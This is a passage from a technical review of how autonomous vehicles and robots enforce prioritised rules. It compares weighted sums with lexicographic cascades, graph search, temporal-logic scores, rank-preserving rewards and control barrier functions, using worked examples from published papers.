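Now the robot switches to carrying bricks, and a developer deletes the cargo rule. Above 4 metres per second, the reward of 5 exceeds the pedestrian penalty of 3, so the total keeps falling as the robot speeds up. It passes the pedestrians at 10 metres per second, which is 6 more than the pedestrian rule allows.

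The pedestrian rule only needed a weight above 2 while the cargo rule supplied the rest of the penalty. Without the cargo rule, it needs a weight above 5, which is the exact-penalty threshold for the new problem. The table shows the robot's speed after different changes to the cargo rule.

| Change to the cargo rule | Pedestrian weight 3 | Pedestrian weight 6 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
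| Limit raised from 3 to 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight lowered from 3 to 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Rule deleted | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The cascade never breaks the pedestrian rule, and neither does the weighted sum when the pedestrian weight is 6. With the cascade, changing the cargo weight has no effect because the cargo rule is the only rule in its tier.

Slack also works differently in the two methods. In the cascade, a slack of 0.5 on the cargo rule lets the robot drive at 3.5, which is still within the pedestrian limit. A weighted planner has only one total, so any tolerance applies to all the rules together. With the original weights, the lowest total is −17, and a planner that accepts any total within 1 of that could drive at 5 and break the pedestrian rule by 1.

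Weights that reproduce the priority order for one set of rules can let the planner break a higher rule when a developer removes a lower one. In the first example from Hajieghrary and colleagues, the top tier limits the sum of two numbers to 8 and the second tier limits the first number to 3. Penalty weights of 1.5 and 5 give (3, 5), the same result as the cascade. Without the second tier, each extra unit of the first number adds 2 to the reward and at most 1.5 to the penalty, so the weighted planner chooses (10, 0) and exceeds the top limit by 2. The cascade would choose (8, 0), which stays within the limit.

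### A bound on the higher rule's excess

Developers can still limit how far a weighted planner goes past the best value of the higher rule. Let *H* be the violation of that rule, *W* its weight and *O* the sum of all the other weighted terms, including any reward for performance. Let *x* be the trajectory the planner chooses and *y* one with the lowest achievable violation, *H*\*. Because *x* has the lowest total,

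*W* × *H*(*x*) + *O*(*x*) ≤ *W* × *H*\* + *O*(*y*).

Rearranging gives

*H*(*x*) − *H*\* ≤ (*O*(*y*) − *O*(*x*)) / *W* ≤ (*w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ) / *W*,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of another term and *R*ᵢ is its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values over the available trajectories. The excess is therefore at most the weighted ranges of the other terms divided by the higher rule's weight.

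The bound doesn't require the problem to be convex, and it holds for any values of the other terms within their ranges. If the violation of the higher-priority rule changes in steps, a bound smaller than one step means that the excess is zero. This gives another derivation of the rule for choosing weights from step sizes.

For continuous violations, the bound can be very loose. After the developer deletes the cargo rule, the robot's only other term is the reward, which has a weighted range of 50. With a pedestrian weight of 3, the bound is about 16.7, while the actual excess is 6. Lowering the bound to 0.5 requires a weight of 100, although any weight above 5 removes the excess. Before the deletion, the bound was about 23.7 because the cargo penalty could vary by 21. Deleting the rule lowered the bound but raised the actual excess, so a developer can't use the bound to predict the effect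 of a change.

Capping the scores of lower-priority rules is more useful when nobody knows in advance what those rules will be. If a developer caps each of these scores at 1, and their weights add up to 10, a weight of 1,000 on the higher rule keeps its score within 0.01 of its lowest achievable value. Without a cap, a new rule with very large scores could outweigh the higher rule.

### Learning lower rules from adversarial data

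Censi and colleagues suggest learning some settings from data, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that cars can adapt to the local driving culture. They claim that if the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking, cars can do this "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". Adversarial data here would be examples an attacker has planted to make the car behave badly.

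The result for total orders supports part of this claim. If four conditions hold, the car's scores on the safety tiers remain the best it can achieve at that planning step, whatever it learns about lower tiers.

Every safety rule must strictly outrank every learned one. In the example of the car and the obstacle, clearance is incomparable with lane keeping, so a manufacturer could rank clearance first. If an attacker then raised the learned minimum clearance to three metres, the car might cross the lane boundary to pass an obstacle that it could have passed safely in its lane. The order protects only the blockage rule from changes to the learned minimum.

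The planner must also minimise the safety tiers exactly or, if it stops early, have a proven limit on how far its answer is from the best one. If it adds the learned scores to the safety scores, only the weighted-sum bound applies, and the attacker can make that bound arbitrarily large when a learned score is uncapped.

The third condition is that the safety metrics must measure everything that matters for safety, because the attacker can influence the choice between trajectories that tie on them. If the collision rule gives a score of zero whenever the car misses a pedestrian, a learned clearance of zero allows the car to pass with a centimetre to spare. The learned clearance was itself a safety margin, and ranking the collision rule above it did not protect it.

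Finally, the car needs a correct model of the world that the attacker cannot corrupt. In Wongpiromsarn's example of a car approaching pedestrians, some pedestrians step into the road only if the car slows down. Keeping its speed gives an expected squared impact speed of 0.225, and slowing gently gives 1.75. If the model left out the 0.9% chance of a pedestrian who reacts to gentle braking, the figure for slowing gently would fall to 0.175, and the planner would wrongly rank slowing as safer. Poisoned data that trained the car's predictions as well as its clearance setting could cause this kind of error without changing the priority order.

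Censi and colleagues cite a similar principle from control theory. In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) designed a controller that uses a learned model of the system to estimate performance and a fixed linear model, with a known limit on its error, to check the constraints. The controller tightens the constraints along the plan to allow for errors that could build up. It also requires the plan to end in a set of states from which a simple feedback law can satisfy the constraints indefinitely.

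Aswani and colleagues prove that if this controller has a feasible plan at the start, it has one at every later step and never breaks a constraint. The proof works for any learned model, however inaccurate, because the controller never uses that model to loosen the constraints. It assumes that the fixed model's error stays within its limit and that the sensors measure the system's full state with at most a bounded error.

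This guarantee is stronger than the one for rulebooks because it ensures that the constraints hold at every future step. But it applies only to hard constraints that the system can satisfy from the start. It doesn't cover cases where every trajectory available to a car leads to a collision, which are the kind rulebooks are designed for.

### Why a guarantee for each step does not cover the whole drive

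A car that uses model predictive control makes a new plan many times a second. Relaxing a lower-priority rule can't worsen the best safety score available at the current step, but it can change the car's position and speed at the next one. All the trajectories available later may then have worse safety scores.

Suppose a car plans two seconds ahead, can brake at 5 m/s², and considers only obstacles it would reach in that time at its current speed. Avoiding collisions is its highest-priority rule, and a lower-priority rule limits its speed to 10 m/s. At that speed, the car starts to account for a stationary lorry when it is 20 metres away, and needs 10 metres to stop.

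If a developer deletes the speed limit, the car might drive at 25 m/s. The lorry now enters the plan at 50 metres, but the car needs 62.5 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the lorry at about 11 m/s. Until the lorry entered the plan, every plan had a collision score of zero with or without the speed limit, so the cascade worked as intended at each step. The speed limit had been preventing a collision that did not yet show up in the collision score.

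*Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) illustrates the same problem with a simulated vehicle that moves at a fixed speed. Its goal is straight ahead, but a narrow dead end lies just beyond its sensor's range. A planner that looks only a short way ahead through known free space would tend to enter the dead end and crash. The paper's method takes a longer route along which the vehicle always has a safe way to continue.

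One solution is to keep the car out of states from which it can no longer avoid a collision. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) calls these states the inevitable collision set. A developer could add a top-priority rule against plans that end in this set. A simpler and more cautious top-priority rule would require every plan to end with the car stopped. In the lorry example, this rule would limit the car to 10 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop in two seconds, and so replace the protection that the lower speed limit had provided.

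The planning horizon matters for the same reason. *Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines a minimal stopping horizon, the number of planning steps a car needs to brake to a halt. Its guarantee that a feasible plan will always exist holds only if the controller plans at least that far ahead. At 25 m/s, the car in the lorry example would have to plan five seconds ahead.

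*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows how such a guarantee continues to hold from one step to the next. The car always keeps a contingency plan that ends in a safe state. At the next step, it can drop the part it has already driven and reuse the rest, so it still has at least one safe plan. The proof assumes that the car starts with a feasible plan, that its estimate of where human drivers could go stays unchanged for longer than the planning horizon, and that drivers do not behave in extremely irrational or hostile ways after that.

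A priority order does not by itself ensure good results over a whole drive. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe a cascade as greedy over the drive even when it solves each step exactly, because it never accepts a slightly worse result now to avoid a much worse one later. They suggest this may be one reason a planner that mostly used weighted sums had a better overall record than the cascade in some of their simulations.

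### When no plan satisfies the top rule

Ranking a rule first does not ensure that the car satisfies it, because the lowest achievable violation may be above zero. In the Iowa State University article, Wongpiromsarn says that safety "should be a hard limit that the system never crosses". According to the same article, a rulebook can't guarantee this, because a car may have no way to avoid harm if a pedestrian steps out too close to it, and it still has to do something.

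Wongpiromsarn proves that if some available trajectory satisfies every rule in a rulebook, then every undominated trajectory does too. If no available trajectory does, an undominated trajectory still exists whenever the car has a finite set of options, but it breaks at least one rule. If a single rule outranks all the others, the top-set result guarantees that the planner satisfies that rule whenever any available trajectory does, even if the planner has to break every other rule.

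In *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints*, Pavlasek, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish between satisfying constraints and being blameless. They start from the top of the priority list and count how many constraints a system satisfies before the first one it breaks. A system is blameless if no available course of action would have given a higher count. In their example, a spacecraft carrying a rover has five priorities: land in the designated area, avoid contaminating site B, avoid contaminating site A, land where the rover can reach B, and land where it can reach A. If the spacecraft can meet only the first four, it is blameless as long as it meets those, even though the rover can't reach A.

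This definition protects lower constraints less than a cascade does. If the spacecraft can't avoid contaminating B, the count stops at B, so the spacecraft can be blameless even if it contaminates A unnecessarily. A cascade would still choose, from the landings that contaminate B least, one that contaminates A least.

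## Planning methods that obey a priority order

The guarantees for higher tiers hold only if the planner finds the trajectory that the priority order ranks first, and in a moving car it has a fraction of a second to do so. Planners usually extend the partial order to a total order of rules or tiers beforehand, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* does, so most of the methods below start from a total order.

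### Solving one problem per tier

A cascade needs the vehicle's current state, a model of how it moves, a prediction of the traffic around it and the ordered tiers. It solves one optimization problem per tier, and after each one it adds a constraint to the later problems that holds that tier at the value just found.

Suppose a car has to pass a parked van on a walled street, where it must fall at least 30 cm short of the required clearance. The first problem minimises this shortfall and returns 30 cm. The second minimises speeding among the trajectories with that shortfall, and the third minimises travel time among those that also speed as little as possible.

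The added constraints cause numerical trouble because they leave the solver very little room. If a trajectory falls 30 cm short, almost any small change to it increases the shortfall slightly, which the constraint forbids. Rounding can also leave the second problem with no solution. If the first solver tolerates tiny errors in the vehicle model, it may report a shortfall of 29.9999 cm that no real trajectory can achieve.

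Developers can allow some slack, but its effect depends on how the rule measures violations. If the violation is the square of the shortfall in metres and its lowest value is zero, a slack of 0.0001 allows a shortfall of 1 cm. The planner will use that centimetre whenever doing so improves a lower tier. Using no slack causes difficulty for gradient-based solvers, because a squared violation has zero gradient at the limit and so gives no information about which direction would break the constraint.

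If every solver finds a global minimum, the cascade returns the lexicographic optimum. Ordinary solvers for driving problems find only local minima, meaning trajectories that no small change would improve. The cascade can then lock in a poor value for a high tier, which the later problems cannot undo.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* describes a planner that filters a set of candidate plans rule by rule. This can save time because the planner runs an optimisation (by branch and bound) only when no remaining candidate meets a rule's threshold.

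### Searching a graph of possible motions

Graph planners replace the continuous problem with a network of positions and the moves between them. Tůmová and colleagues write each part of a robot's mission in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They translate the formulas into automata, small machines that use what is true at each position to track whether the robot has obeyed the formula so far. A single search over the network and the automata together finds the path with the highest total reward, so the planner doesn't have to try every subset of the mission.

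Because a path either satisfies a formula or doesn't, rewards of 4, 2 and 1 are enough to reproduce a strict order of three formulas.

Reyes Castro and colleagues also use automata to measure violations. For each rule, they find the shortest total duration that must be removed from a trajectory for the rest to obey the rule. That duration, multiplied by the rule's weight, is the trajectory's "level of unsafety" for that rule. To compute this during the search, they add transitions to each automaton that let a path continue after breaking the rule but raise its level of unsafety. They add up the levels within each tier and compare paths lexicographically by these totals. Travel time decides between paths that tie on every tier.

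In a made-up example, a van blocks the lane between points A and C. The top rule forbids driving on the pavement, and the second forbids driving in the oncoming lane.

| Move | Pavement (s) | Oncoming lane (s) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A, in lane | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Start to B, moving out early | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A to C, over the pavement | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A to C, in the oncoming lane | 0 | 3 | 3 |
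| B to C, in the oncoming lane | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C to goal, in lane | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The car can reach C in three ways, with total costs of (2, 0, 6), (0, 3, 7) and (0, 4, 5). The second is lexicographically smallest, so the planner keeps only that one. It can do this before evaluating the rest of the route, because adding the same costs to two lists never changes which list is smaller. On the best route, the car drives to A, passes the van in the oncoming lane and reaches the goal at a total cost of (0, 3, 12).

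If the map also contains a road around the block that takes 60 seconds and breaks no rule, that route has cost (0, 0, 60) and becomes the best one. The car then drives 48 seconds longer to avoid 3 seconds in the oncoming lane.

With a partial order, the planner may have to keep more than one route to each point. If the pavement rule and the oncoming-lane rule are incomparable but both outrank travel time, neither (2, 0, 6) nor (0, 3, 7) is better than the other. The planner can still discard (0, 4, 5), because (0, 3, 7) does better on the oncoming-lane rule, which outranks travel time. On a large map, the number of routes to keep can grow very quickly.

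Some rules depend on what the car did earlier. For example, a car may enter a junction only if it has stopped at the line. The planner therefore searches over combinations of a position and the current state of every automaton. The numbers of states multiply across rules, so ten rules with two states each can give 1,024 versions of every position.

A fixed network may not contain the best trajectory. Reyes Castro and colleagues build theirs as they search, with a method based on the sampling planner RRT*:

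1. Pick a random position and heading.
2. Find nearby points already in the network, within a radius that shrinks as the network grows.
3. Compute a drivable path from each of them to the new point, and reject any path that hits an obstacle.
4. Reach the new point from the neighbour that gives the lowest level of unsafety, and use travel time to break ties.
5. Check whether any neighbour now has a better route through the new point.

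They prove that the method is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its trajectory converges to the best one with probability one as the number of samples goes to infinity. The work per sample grows with the logarithm of the number of samples and with the square of the size of the combined automaton. The proof doesn't bound how bad the trajectory may be when the planner has to stop. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues caution that proofs from formal methods apply to the model of a system and not to the system itself.

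In the simulations, the planned route could change considerably with more computing time. In one test, the rules covered pavements, the direction of travel and crossings of the dotted centre line. After 60 seconds, the route's level of unsafety was 28.3 in the lowest tier and zero in the tiers above. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route with a level of 1.6. In another test, an early solution crossed a solid line twice and a later one crossed it once.

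Weights can also work inside a priority order, as they did in the third tier. Its two rules had weights of 1 per unit of time spent facing the wrong way and 10 per crossing of a dotted line. When two obstacles were close together, the car stayed out of its lane between them because this scored 84.1, lower than the 87.4 for returning.

Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart, travelling at about 10 km/h, pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane. To run fast enough, the planner pruned parts of the network the cart could no longer reach and stopped sampling once the level of unsafety had nearly stopped changing.

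Graph search works when violations add up along a route, as time in the wrong lane does, but it can fail when a rule counts only the worst moment. Suppose two routes reach the same point with scores of (1, 5) and (2, 0), where the first number is the worst breach so far of the top rule. The planner discards the second route. If every way forward then involves a top-rule breach of 3, the final scores are (3, 5) and (3, 0), and the discarded route was better. Halder and colleagues say graph search doesn't suit their own planner because it needs separable scores, and their rules often count only the worst moment.

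### Signal temporal logic and sampled trajectories

Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, which applies operators such as "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities. Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula with some margin and negative when it breaks it. If the limit is 50 km/h and a car drives at 45, 48 and then 53 km/h, its margins are 5, 2 and −3. The formula "always below the limit" scores −3, the smallest margin, and "eventually below the limit" scores 5, the largest. A formula that joins two requirements with "and" gets the lower of their scores. The violation is the size of a negative score, or zero if the score isn't negative.

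This standard score measures only the worst deviation, which is a problem for a planner that has to break rules. If a car is already one metre outside its lane, a trajectory that returns at once and one that never returns both have a worst deviation of one metre, so they score the same. Scores that count only the duration of a breach ignore its size. In one junction simulation, a car using such a score moved aside for an ambulance, left the road and never came back.

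The planner therefore scores a breach by both distance and time. At each moment of a breach, it looks at every later moment and adds the size of the breach then to a weight multiplied by the fraction of the planning horizon that has passed by then. The score is the largest of these sums. The driving tests used a horizon of 15 steps and a weight of 15, so each further step outside the lane adds 1. If the car stays one metre out for five more steps, the score is 6, and for ten more steps it is 11. The weight trades metres against seconds within one rule and can't affect the priorities between rules.

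The planner then packs the violation levels of all the rules into the binary digits of one whole number. The driving tests had 12 rules. For the top two, on physical limits and collisions, the planner recorded only whether the trajectory broke them, which took one digit each. The other ten rules had 32 levels each and took five digits each. The total of 52 digits just fits into a double-precision number.

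The sampling solver that minimises this number is a version of model predictive path integral control. It starts from a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, adds random changes to create up to 1,000 variants, and simulates each one. It then averages the changes, giving far more weight to variants with low scores, and uses the result as the starting point for the next round. Over 20 rounds it reduces the number of variants and the size of the changes. It returns the best trajectory found in any round.

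In theory the method converges to the best possible trajectory, but only with unlimited samples. On 10,000 simple problems for which Halder and colleagues could calculate the true optimum, its average score was 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for a baseline version of the solver. These percentages are a poor measure of performance on the lower rules, because a difference of one level on the top rule affects the score more than the worst possible results on all the others combined.

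Halder and colleagues then compared the planner with a cascade on 1,750 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The cascade used the same sampling solver and levels.

| Method | Average solving time | Scenarios without a feasible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Single packed score | 0.38 s | none |
| Cascade | 4.9 s | 51.3% |

When both methods found a plan, the plans were nearly identical in quality. The cascade took about 13 times as long, roughly as expected given that it solves 12 problems instead of one.

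The failures are weaker evidence about cascades in general. This version enforced each tier's value by discarding every sample that did not match it, and often had no samples left. But the best trajectory from one tier always satisfies the constraints for the next, so a cascade that kept it as a candidate would always have a plan to return, although it might not find a much better one.

Planning with the packed score was also too slow as tested. The simulated car is supposed to replan every 0.2 seconds, but the average plan took 0.38 seconds on a workstation processor. Evaluating the rules for thousands of trajectories took most of that time, so the choice of robustness score made little difference to planning time.

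In the most detailed test, the car had to turn left at a busy junction with an ambulance behind it. It moved right to let the ambulance pass, returned to its lane and started to cross. Another driver then cut in front, and the car braked hard and followed. The planner assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current velocity, so it reacted only once the cut-in had begun.

Halder and colleagues also compared their solver with five others on the same packed score, and it did at least as well in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the other solver. All of these tests used the lexicographic objective and none included a conventional weighted sum, so they can't show whether the priority order makes a car drive better than well-tuned weights would.

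Halder and colleagues see the minimum-violation planner as a fallback. A normal planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. The minimum-violation planner chooses which rules to break only if both fail. Because it breaks rules deliberately, they want a human operator or an automatic checker to approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

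### Rewards that preserve the ranking

In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) wanted an objective with gradients that a fast solver could follow. They rank trajectories only by which rules each trajectory satisfies. *N* rules give 2ᴺ possible combinations of satisfied and broken rules. A trajectory that satisfies every rule ranks first, one that breaks only the lowest-priority rule ranks second, and so on.

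The planner gives the *i*-th rule a bonus of *a*ᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ if the trajectory satisfies it, where *a* is slightly more than 2. It then adds the average robustness of all the rules, after scaling each to lie between −*a*/2 and *a*/2. With three rules and *a* = 2.01, the bonuses are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01:

| Rank | Rules satisfied | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
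| 3 | 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 only | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 only | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 only | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

Neighbouring ranks are always at least 2.01 apart, and the average robustness of two trajectories can't differ by more than that. A trajectory with a higher rank therefore always gets a higher reward. Veer and colleagues call this a rank-preserving reward and prove that it works for any number of rules when *a* is greater than 2. The reward is a weighted sum whose weights are designed in advance. The weights stay small because each rule has only two outcomes, and the largest is about 4,350 for 12 rules.

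The bonuses jump when a trajectory starts to satisfy a rule. The planner replaces each jump with a steep S-shaped curve so that the reward has usable gradients. The smoothed reward has many local maxima, so the planner works in two stages. It first tries 7,776 coarse trajectories, one for each sequence of five actions chosen from six combinations of steering and acceleration, and keeps the one with the highest reward. A graphics processor does this in under 0.04 seconds. The planner then improves that trajectory with ten steps of a gradient-based optimiser.

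Veer and colleagues compare these two optimisations with the 2ᴺ that a planner might need if it naively tested each pattern of satisfied rules in turn. A cascade is a fairer comparison because it needs only *N*. With six rules, the naive search needs up to 64 optimisations and the cascade needs six, while the reward needs two however many rules there are.

The planner ran at about 7 to 10 Hz in 2022, on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Average planning times were between 0.091 and 0.105 seconds in six scenarios, and the slowest plan took 0.133 seconds. In four of them, the car came up behind a stationary vehicle:

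- With a gap in the next lane, it crossed the dashed line.
- With another car alongside, it used the shoulder.
- When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped, because the minimum-speed rule ranked below both line rules.
- When the vehicle blocked only part of the lane, it passed without breaking any rule.

The settings were the same throughout. But the planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move, and the gradient steps are not guaranteed to reach the best trajectory.

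The reward preserves the order of the satisfaction patterns but loses most of the information about how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. Robustness affects the reward only through the average, which weights every rule equally. Suppose two trajectories both end in a collision and both satisfy the comfort rule. The first has a collision score of −1 and a comfort score of 1, for an average of 0. The second has a much lighter collision, with scores of −0.2 and 0.1, for an average of −0.05. The reward ranks the heavier collision higher because the ride is smoother. A cascade that minimised violations would choose the lighter one.

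Smoothing the jumps can also reverse the ranking when a trajectory only just satisfies or breaks a rule. In an example with two rules, *a* = 2.01 and the steepness of 30 that Veer and colleagues use for an illustration, one trajectory satisfies the top rule by 0.01 and breaks the lower one by 0.5, while another breaks the top rule by 0.01 and satisfies the lower one by 0.5. The first should rank higher, but its reward is 2.08 and the second's is 3.97. A steeper curve narrows the range in which this happens, but leaves the solver with flatter slopes everywhere else. Tightening the top rule's limit, as designers do with squared hinges, would also help.

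### Weights that separate during the search

No fixed weights can rank every pair of trajectories lexicographically when violations are continuous. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) therefore change the weights during the search. Their planner minimises a weighted sum of rule violations, with weights of 1, 1/λ, 1/λ² and so on from the top rule down, and gradually increases λ. They prove that for any two trajectories, the sum ranks them correctly once λ is large enough.

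The λ required depends on the pair, and it has no upper limit when differences on the top rule can be arbitrarily small. Starting with an enormous λ would make the solver unstable, because the slopes of the different rules would differ so much in size. The solver would also ignore the lower rules from the start, as a cascade does.

Ignoring them can lead to poor solutions when the solver finds only local minima. Penlington and colleagues give an example with two variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between −2 and 2. The top rule has violation (*x*₂² − 1)², so any point with *x*₂ = 1 or *x*₂ = −1 satisfies it. The second rule has violation (*x*₁ − 1)² + (*x*₂ − 2)². The lexicographic optimum is (1, 1), where the second violation is 1.

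A gradient-based cascade that starts at a negative *x*₂ moves to *x*₂ = −1, the nearest value that satisfies the top rule. It has to stay there while it minimises the second rule, so it ends at (1, −1), where it violates the second rule by 9. If the second rule has enough weight at the start, it pulls the search towards positive *x*₂ before the top rule dominates.

The result depends on how fast λ grows. Penlington and colleagues tried three schedules from 10,000 random starting points, where *k* is the number of steps taken so far:

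| λ after *k* steps | Starts that reached the lexicographic optimum |
|---|---|
| 1.1ᵏ | 2.5% |
| 1 + 0.1*k* | 73.5% |
| (*k* + 1)^(1/4) | 100% |

Under the first schedule, the weights on the second rule add up to only 10 over the entire search, so that rule can move the solution only a limited distance. To avoid this, Penlington and colleagues show that the lowest rule's weights must add up to infinity. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the second schedule meets it and still ended at the wrong point from about a quarter of the starts.

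They also prove that the search always approaches points where no small change improves the top rule to first order. A cascade with a local solver gives the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't establish that such a point is the best for the top rule, and it doesn't cover the lower rules. The proof requires smooth rules, so the planner has to approximate rules with kinks, such as one based on the distance to the nearest of several vehicles.

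Penlington and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations based on recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. Each method had 480 solver steps per plan. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. The cascade's average violations were higher on every rule, mostly because of a few bad cases. In two of these, it settled on a poor trajectory, and the car left the road and stopped.

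A second test used 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The car could wait behind it or change lanes, and the priority order favoured changing lanes because it ranked arriving on time above keeping to the lane. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 variants and the cascade in none. Penlington and colleagues compared the results rule by rule and judged their method better in 13 variants.

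In the other two variants, it broke a higher rule that the cascade obeyed. In one, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for 0.2 seconds, and in the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder. Averaged over all 15 variants, the cascade did better on each of the top three rules, including collisions, where its violation was 0.000056 against 0.0038. Under a strict priority order, those averages would make the cascade the better method, even though it lost most of the individual comparisons.

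The schedule for λ may be part of the reason. In the driving tests, λ was the eighth root of *k* + 1, which reaches only about 2.2 after 480 steps, when the planner had to return a trajectory. At that point each rule had little more than twice the weight of the next, and the top rule had about 22 times the weight of the bottom one. The proof describes what happens as λ goes to infinity, but the planner was still using an ordinary weighted sum with modest weights. Increasing λ faster would separate the rules more clearly within 480 steps, but the search could get stuck, as it did under the first schedule in the toy problem.

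## Priority orders in feedback controllers and learned policies

The planners in the previous section compare whole trajectories, and even the fastest took about a tenth of a second. Many vehicles and robots also have a feedback controller, a faster layer that chooses the next steering, braking or motor command from the current state. It needs priorities too, because a command that satisfies one rule can violate another. Some designers write the priorities into the controller as constraints, and others train a policy to follow them.

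### Keeping a system inside a safe set

A control barrier function *h* gives each state of the system a number that is negative when the state is unsafe. The controller limits how fast this number may fall. In the simplest version, its command must satisfy

(rate of change of *h*) ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. Suppose a robot sets its speed directly, *h* is its distance from a wall, and α is 0.5 per second. At 4 metres the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s, at 1 metre it may approach at 0.5 m/s, and at the wall it may not approach at all. A system that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition stays safe.

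A car controls its acceleration, not its speed, so the distance alone is not enough. For the earlier car that could brake at 5 m/s² and met a stationary lorry, a designer could define *h* as the gap minus the stopping distance, which is *v*²/10 at speed *v*. When *h* reaches zero, the condition requires full braking, and the car stops just as the gap closes, so a designer would add a margin. The condition prevents the collision that the planner with a two-second horizon failed to avoid, as long as the sensors detect the lorry early enough.

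In most vehicle models, the condition is linear in the command once the state is known. The controller can therefore find the safe command closest to the one it would otherwise have used by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied this to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with the performance goal as a soft constraint and the safety condition as a hard one.

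### When safety conditions conflict

A controller with several safety conditions may have no command that meets them all. Suppose a robot in a corridor can move half a metre forward before it is too close to a person standing ahead. A trolley is rolling towards the robot from behind at 2 m/s and is one metre from being too close. If α is 1 per second, the first condition limits the robot to 0.5 m/s and the second requires at least 1 m/s. Limits on braking and steering make such conflicts more common. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that the program can then have a solution in only part of the state space.

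The usual remedy is to give each condition a slack variable, the amount by which the command breaks it, and add the weighted squares of these amounts to the cost function. (In a cascade, slack is a tolerance that the designer sets in advance.) If both conditions have the same very large weight, the robot moves at 0.75 m/s and breaks each by 0.25. Raising both weights further by the same factor does not help, because only their ratio determines how the breach is divided. If the condition that protects the person has 100 times the weight of the other, the robot moves at about 0.505 m/s. As with any squared penalty, no finite ratio completely removes the breach of the protective condition.

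Penalising slack variables with different weights produces a weighted sum, although some papers describe it as a priority order. In *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), a barrier function has "higher priority" when its slack variable has a larger weight. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), on uncrewed boats, adds heavily penalised slack only to the conditions that leave the optimisation program without a solution. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that slack guarantees that the program has a solution, but not that the resulting command is safe.

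Designers can protect the most important condition by giving it no slack. The robot in the corridor then moves at exactly 0.5 m/s. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) suggests weights as large as 10¹², but recommends slack only for constraints that have low priority or that the spacecraft may violate. If several constraints have slack, the weights still determine how the violation is divided among them.

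Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) ranked several barrier functions in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*. They first kept the top condition as a hard constraint and put the slack for all the others into one program, but the result was too sensitive to the weights. Poorly chosen weights could reduce the violation of a lower condition while increasing that of a higher one. They then solved a separate program for each condition, holding fixed the slack found for each higher condition, as a cascade does. *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) likewise replaces tuned trade-offs with nested problems that put safety first.

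Each program that Lee and colleagues solve also penalises departures from the desired command, so a weight still determines how far the robot leaves its route to respect a lower-priority condition. In simulation, a larger weight kept the robot further out of the less dangerous of two regions but increased its tracking error. With very large weights, the robot went so far off its route that it had trouble returning.

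They also tested two controllers on a four-legged robot that had to cross a space with heavy boxes in one region and a lighter box in another. Both controllers strictly enforced the higher-priority condition, avoiding the heavy boxes. With ordinary weighted slack on the lower-priority condition, the robot reached its goal but hit the lighter box. With the hierarchical method, which compares each command with the best one for the lower-priority condition, the robot avoided the lighter box.

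### Relaxing rules in reverse order of priority

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* applies barrier functions to eight traffic rules, which cover clearance from pedestrians, parked vehicles and moving vehicles, staying in the drivable area, lane keeping, maximum and minimum speed, and comfort. The paper sorts the rules into ranked classes, with minimum speed alone at the bottom and lane keeping and comfort sharing the class above it.

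The method first simulates the drive with every rule enforced, solving a quadratic program at each time step. If any step has no solution, it starts again with the lowest class relaxed. It then tries relaxing only the second-lowest class, then both classes together, then only the third-lowest, and so on until the whole drive is feasible. Three classes allow eight attempts, and each additional class doubles the number. The attempts follow the same ranking of satisfied and broken rules that Veer and colleagues built into their reward.

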